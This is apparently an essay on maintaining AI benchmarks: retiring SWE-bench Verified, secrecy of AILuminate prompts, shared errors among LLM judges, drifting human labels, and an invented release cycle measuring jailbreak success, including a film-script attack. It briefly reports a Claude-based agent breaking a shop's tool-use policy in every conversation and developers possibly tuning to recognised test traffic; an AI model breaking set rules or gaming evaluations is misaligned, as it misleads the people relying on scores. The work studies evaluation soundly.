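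If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound. The best model scored 80.3%, which means it passed 587 tasks, so at least 105 of those must have been broken. Broken tasks can therefore raise scores as well as limit them. Some tests were too weak and accepted incomplete fixes. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

Like its predecessor, SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from the histories of software projects. Developers on these projects write each test to check one change, often after long discussions that the AI system never sees. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write new tasks specifically for testing AI.

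### When to repair and when to retire

Repair makes sense if the owner can identify the bad items and replace them with ones the tested systems haven't seen, and if enough of the old items remain sound to connect the new scores with the old ones. AILuminate's reserve prompts were made for this kind of repair. Repair was also a reasonable choice for SWE-bench in 2024, since the known faults were in specific problems that reviewers could remove.

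By 2026, retiring SWE-bench Verified was a better choice than repairing it for comparing leading models. Rewriting the tests for 82 problems would have made the grading fairer, but models had already been trained on the original fixes. Removing the faulty problems wouldn't have solved this, because the rest came from the same public projects. New problems from those projects would have stayed unseen only until the next round of training, and replacing most of the problems would have created a new test under the old name.

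An owner can make this decision before the best score reaches 100%. If at least 16% of the problems are faulty and the leading models are 2 points apart, the faults could easily account for the difference. The same test might still show that one model is much better than another if their scores are 40 points apart and they had similar exposure to the answers.

Old items can also remain useful outside the main score. A safety prompt that every good chatbot passes no longer helps to rank them, but a sudden failure on it would be a serious warning about a new release, so MLCommons could keep some retired prompts to catch such failures. Retired tests can also stay available for reference. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists Terminal-Bench 2.1 and FrontierCode 1.1 as "legacy" evaluations, while the company's main index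 uses versions 4.0 and 2.0.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders such as METR and Epoch AI could examine SWE-bench Verified and find its faults without OpenAI's permission because its problems, tests and solutions were public. But because the solutions were public, they also ended up in training data. Hiding AILuminate's prompts makes them harder to train on, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing if its judge scored a whole category of replies wrongly.

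Only 5% of the 24,000 prompts are public. Researchers can run their own judges on those, as Messing did, but they can't reproduce an official grade. McGregor and colleagues recommend more secrecy for benchmarks that inform real decisions, but not for all benchmarks, because researchers need shared data to compare methods and find out why a system fails.

The official prompts are also not completely secret. When MLCommons tests a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives them. MLCommons arranges this openly so that thousands of harmful requests don't trigger the developer's abuse filters, but this may make the test traffic easy to recognise and save. MLCommons relies on rules against tuning systems to the test and can ban developers who break them. Comparing scores on long-used prompts with scores on fresh ones of similar difficulty would give some evidence of whether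 the rules work.

MLCommons could allow more scrutiny without publishing the whole test. Outside auditors could sign confidentiality agreements, draw their own random sample of official prompts and replies, and have them labeled by people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts. MLCommons could then publish the judge's two error rates for each hazard, which would reveal very little about the prompts.

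MLCommons could also publish official prompts after retiring them, along with the replies and verdicts. Its contracts with the prompt suppliers allow it to release the prompts. Outsiders could then check past grades, though only after people had relied on them. The published verdicts would also help developers train a copy of the judge, so MLCommons might have to replace the judge before releasing the verdicts.

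## Using judges, backward inference and human labels together

Whether its prompts are public or secret, a benchmark needs regular checks on its judge, and human labels are usually the most expensive part of those checks. An October 2026 study shows how owners can go wrong if, to save money, they run several judges instead and treat agreement among them as a sign that the verdicts are right.

### Five judges that agreed more, but not with people

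Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether rewriting the parts of a rubric that judges disagree about improves their verdicts, since disagreement may mean the rubric is unclear. They split the rubrics of three datasets into 75 small criteria and had five judges (three Claude models and one small model each from OpenAI and Google) apply them to a development sample. An editor model then rewrote the 23 criteria that the judges disagreed about most, without seeing any human labels. As a control, it rewrote 23 other criteria in the same way.

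The judges then scored new items from SummEval (news summaries), HealthBench (medical conversations) and USR (casual conversations). The study took about 130,000 requests. These were the changes from the original rubric, with 95% intervals:

| Dataset | Agreement among judges | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
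| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

The middle column uses Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but works for any number of raters. The last column uses a different measure for each dataset, so its rows aren't comparable. After correction for the number of tests, only the SummEval gain among judges was statistically significant.

On SummEval, the targeted edits raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, while the control edits barely changed it. But the judges agreed slightly more with the experts after the control edits (0.516) than after the targeted ones (0.494), though that difference could be due to chance.

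Without human labels, the editor can't tell which reading of an unclear criterion the annotators intended. Suppose a rubric counts a jailbreak as successful if the reply gives "useful help". Some judges take this to mean useful to a beginner, and others useful to an expert. If the editor specifies a beginner but the annotators meant an expert, the judges will agree more but give the wrong labels. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using human labels or the original instructions to decide what they mean.

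The study doesn't rule out that clarifying a rubric sometimes helps. Its intervals include small improvements, the editor came from the same family as three of the judges, and the HealthBench edits affected only 15% of the test items.

### Why unanimous judges can be wrong

Judges can share an error even when the rubric is clear. While checking their set-up, Han and Kim tried a HealthBench criterion that an answer meets only if it asks no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna both passed an answer that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. Haiku's verdict was a pass even though its explanation correctly stated that the answer should fail.

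Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such shared errors reduce the value of a panel. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The 1,000 sentence pairs each had 100 human labels, and the majority label counted as correct. The formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth is:

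independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

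Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with the majority. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, because the average correlation between models' errors was about 0.39 for models from different companies and 0.44 for models from the same one.

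Shared errors seem to matter more when quality is subjective. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna et al., 2026) compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, the judges' scores correlated with one another about as strongly (0.356) as the human raters' scores did (0.357), but the correlation between judges and humans was only 0.207. On a rubric with checkable requirements, the correlation between judges and humans was 0.418, close to the 0.474 among humans.

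Backward inference and plain judging answer different questions, so they should make some different mistakes. But both rely on language models, and agreement between them doesn't prove that either is right.

### What each pattern of results suggests

Anchors reveal changes in the judge, but their text stays the same when a company releases a stronger agent, so they can't reveal new mistakes the judge makes on that agent's answers. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, used three fixed judges to assess code patches from 35 AI agents on 250 SWE-bench Verified problems. On the same problems, the judges wrongly accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half.

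The reference verdicts came from software tests, and OpenAI's audit showed that some of these tests are faulty. Another language model reviewed a sample of the patches that had failed the tests but that most judges had accepted, and it disagreed with 23% of the test results. The disagreement rate was no higher for stronger agents, so faulty tests probably don't explain the pattern.

Running all the checks on the same release can narrow down the cause of a change:

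| Pattern | Likely cause | Other possible causes | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor scores move | The judge, its prompt or its software changed | Normal variation between runs | Score the anchors several times in one day |
| Anchor scores hold, but the judge and backward inference disagree more on new answers | The answers are of a new kind, or one method fails on them | The model used for backward inference changed | Run backward inference on the anchors, and have people label the disagreements |
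| Both automatic methods agree, but fresh human labels differ | The methods share an error | The human standard moved | Have the same annotators relabel old anchors |
| New annotators label old anchors differently | The human standard or the guidelines moved | The annotators are inconsistent | Repeat some items, and have the annotators apply the old guidelines |
| The score changes, but every check holds | The chatbot or the attack set changed | The samples were too small to reveal a problem | Run the old attacks on both versions of the chatbot, and label more replies |

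Several causes can occur at once. For example, a vendor may update the judge in the same month that the company revises its policy. Relabelling the anchors and rescoring them with the old judge can separate the two changes, but only if the old judge is still available.

More labels may not resolve the disagreement in the third pattern, because the judge and the human labelers may be applying different rules. Li also compared two customer-service agents, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On retail tasks, the Claude agent's success rate was 9 points higher than the GPT-4o agent's according to the reference score, but 18 points lower according to the judge GPT-6 Sol.

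The shop's policy barred agents from using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and nearly a third of the judge's explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations cited it. The reference score depended only on whether the database ended up in the right state. But the judge had been instructed to assess whether the agent followed the policy, so it was not clearly wrong to enforce the rule. The company has to decide whether the rule should count.

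### When the human standard moves

Annotation guidelines often change while people are still using them. *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of labelled medical papers about prion diseases, lists several such changes. For example, its annotators didn't label "brain" as an anatomical location at first, but later did. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes how a project to relabel ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, revised the names and definitions of its categories partway through, so the annotators had to go back over images they had already finished.

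People can also start labelling differently even when the guidelines stay the same. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which examples of a common phrasing in research papers they found annoying. The researchers repeated 80 examples without telling them. One annotator gave the same label 61 times and the other 67. The second annotator also labelled 5.6% of examples from 2026 papers as annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another batch on a different day. The examples were in random order, so they probably don't explain the difference.

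A company should repeat some replies in each batch, without telling the annotators, to learn how much their labels normally vary. If new annotators disagree with the old anchor labels no more often than with their own labels on the repeated replies, there is little evidence that the standard has moved. If they disagree more often, the company can ask them to relabel the anchors under the old guidelines. If their labels then match the old ones, the guidelines caused the change.

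Human mistakes also make judges look worse. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that error rates calculated from imperfect human labels measure how often a judge disagrees with the annotators, not how often it is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed and a perfect judge flags exactly those 50. The annotators also recognise all 50, but wrongly mark 19 of the 950 failures (2%) as successes. The judge then seems to have missed 19 of 69 successes, or 28%.

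### An invented release cycle

All the numbers in this example are invented. The next spring, the company from earlier sections releases a new version of its chatbot and adds an attack that asks for harmful material in the form of a film script. It runs the attack set, saves all 3,000 replies with their settings, and works through the checks in this order:

1. **Anchors:** The judge and the reconstruction game both rescore 200 anchors. The judge changes three verdicts and the game changes five, which is normal for repeated runs.
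2. **Human standard:** The current annotators relabel 50 anchors without seeing the old labels and match 47 of them. They are about as consistent on secretly repeated replies.
3. **New replies:** The judge and the game score all 3,000 replies. They disagree on 240, or 8%, compared with 4% in autumn.
4. **Fresh labels:** People label all 240 disagreements and random samples of the agreements, without seeing either verdict.

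| Judge's verdict | Game's verdict | Replies | Labelled | Real successes among those labelled | Estimated real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 360 | 100 | 90 | 324 |
| Success | Failure | 180 | 180 | 60 | 60 |
| Failure | Success | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Failure | Failure | 2,400 | 300 | 9 | 72 |
| Total | | 3,000 | 640 | 189 | 486 (16.2%) |

As in the autumn check, the last column scales each sample up to its whole group. The estimated attack success rate is 16.2%, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The judge alone would have given 18%, and the game alone 14%.

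Overall, the judge caught 384 of the estimated 486 successes (79%) and wrongly flagged 156 of the 2,514 failures (6%). These rates are close to autumn's 82% and nearly 6%, but wrong flags were much more common for the new attack. The judge wrongly flagged at least 90 of the 300 replies to film-script requests, mostly scripts that mentioned a crime without explaining how to commit it.

The company therefore recalibrates. It publishes 16.2%, adds some of the labelled scripts to its anchors, and uses the human labels to clarify the rubric. It gives the revised rubric a new version number and uses it to rescore the saved replies. It also reports results on the old attacks separately, since autumn's score didn't include film scripts.

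If the false alarms had been rare and spread across many attacks, it could have kept the judge unchanged. It would have replaced the judge if the judge's anchor scores had collapsed, or if a candidate had done clearly better on the labelled replies, weighted in the same way. Testing candidates only on the disagreements would have favoured those that differ from the current judge.

The company should decide how many replies to label before it sees any results. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated evaluators who recalculated a standard 95% interval after every new result. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only about 54% of the simulations, so someone who stops when the result looks decisive will often be misled. Methods designed for repeated checks, like the betting method for anchors, avoid this problem but need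 more data.

### The errors in replies that nobody checks

The company could have saved 400 labels by checking only the 240 disagreements. The judge was wrong on 150 of them, or 62.5%, but this says little about the other replies. Assuming that both methods were right whenever they agreed would not have solved the problem:

| | Agreements assumed correct | Agreements sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 15.0% | 16.2% |
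| Share of real successes that the judge catches | 93% | 79% |
| Share of failures that the judge wrongly flags | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| Share of all verdicts that are wrong | 5.0% | 8.6% |

Labelling only the cases where the judge and backward inference disagree misses an estimated 108 errors that both methods make, including 72 successful attacks that neither detected. Because these shared errors go uncounted, the judge appears more accurate when the two methods share more of them.

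Medical researchers call this mistake discrepant resolution. It means comparing a new test with an imperfect older one, then using a third test only on the patients for whom the first two disagree. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that experts typically advise against this because it gives biased estimates. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on the problems with discrepant resolution.

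*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark, shows how to check the labels that language models agree on as well as those they disagree on. Two rounds of labelling by language models agreed on 1,400 tasks and disagreed on 107. Experts settled the disagreements, and reviewers checked 90 of the agreed tasks without seeing the earlier labels. They found two errors, 2.2% of the sample. Both were in a small group of tasks that the researchers had oversampled, so the weighted estimate of the error rate across all 1,400 tasks was lower, at 0.85%, or about 12 tasks. The reviewers found no errors among 40 tasks in another group, but that group's true error rate could still be as high as about 7.5%.

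Weighting works only if each reply has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Ameur and colleagues recommend a minimum chance for every group, even those where the judge seems reliable. They tested this on a partly simulated benchmark of four agents. When they corrected every agent's score with the same two error rates, the average error for one agent was about 25 percentage points, and the ranking was wrong in all 250 runs. With random human audits, the average error stayed below 0.3 points for every agent.

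### Has anyone tested the full combination?

No published study appears to have followed judges, backward inference and fresh human labels together over several releases. Davis and colleagues compared all three on the same answers, but only at one point in time and without combining them. They warn against using their game alone to certify that a model is safe.

Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026) combine a judge with selective human review in *AURA*. Their system starts from a small set of human-checked comparisons, learns to predict when people will agree with the judge, and sends uncertain cases to reviewers. They warn that a starting set of supposedly reliable examples can inherit the judge's bias. AURA doesn't use backward inference or track changes over time.

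Each part of the routine therefore has some supporting evidence, but the complete routine and the table of patterns are untested. To test them, researchers could change the judge, the chatbot or the human guidelines over several simulated releases, then count how often the checks identified the right cause.

### Whether a small team should just label more

The automatic methods are cheap to run. The reconstruction game makes up to seven calls per reply, or 21,000 for the invented release. At Han and Kim's average price per request, these calls would cost less than $40, although longer replies or larger models would cost more. Two people labelling all 640 replies would each need about eight hours at the pace of Bin Safi's volunteers. The game's prompts, decoys and model also need their own version numbers and anchors.

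In the invented release, the game barely improves the estimate. Labelling 640 randomly chosen replies would give a margin of error of 2.8 points. Sampling flagged and passed replies separately, using only the judge's verdicts, would reduce it to about 2.1 points, and adding the game would reduce it to 2.0. The game mainly helped by revealing the problem with film scripts, which a random sample might also have shown if the annotators had looked at each attack separately.

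Evidence from real systems also supports labelling more tasks. When Li compared successive versions of coding agents using 80 tasks with known outcomes, adding a judge's verdicts narrowed the interval by only about 5%, from 14.9 points to 14.2. Labelling about eight more tasks would have narrowed it as much. Concentrating the labels on tasks where the judge's verdicts on the two versions differed gave an interval of 15.0 points, no better than choosing tasks at random.

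A small team should therefore start with random human labels and use its judge to divide the replies into flagged and passed groups. Anchors are worth adding early because the team can reuse them at every release. Backward inference is most useful if attacks often produce confident but off-topic answers, or if the team has thousands of replies and needs help finding the unusual ones. Ameur and colleagues similarly recommend random human audits by default, with panels of judges as an additional check.
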